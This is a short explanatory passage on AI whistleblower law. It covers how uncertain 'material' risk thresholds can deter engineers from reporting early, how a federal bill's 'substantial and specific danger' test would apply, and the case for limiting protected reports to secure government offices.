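People who warn early also face uncertainty because the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Suppose that an engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% in January, 5% in June and 40% in December, as test results accumulate. If a court would set the threshold at 5%, the law protects a report in June but not in January, when the company could have changed the design most cheaply. Because the engineer can't know the threshold in advance, they may wait for better evidence or say nothing.

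The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that its "substantial and specific danger" test suits uncertain AI risks better, because courts haven't required a catastrophe when federal employees rely on the same test. Bullock and Arnold expect it would still exclude highly speculative future harms. Both claims can be true, because the test lowers the required size of the harm more than the required evidence. The engineer's January report might fail under the federal bill too.

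Lawmakers have a reason to set some threshold for protection. A law that protected every disclosure about a frontier model could let a rival obtain secrets by hiring an employee who knows them, and publishing details of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. LawAI suggests that if companies worry about their secrets, the law could protect only reports to a government office that can keep the information safe. A mistaken warning would then harm the company much less, so lawmakers could more safely protect people who report while the evidence is still weak.
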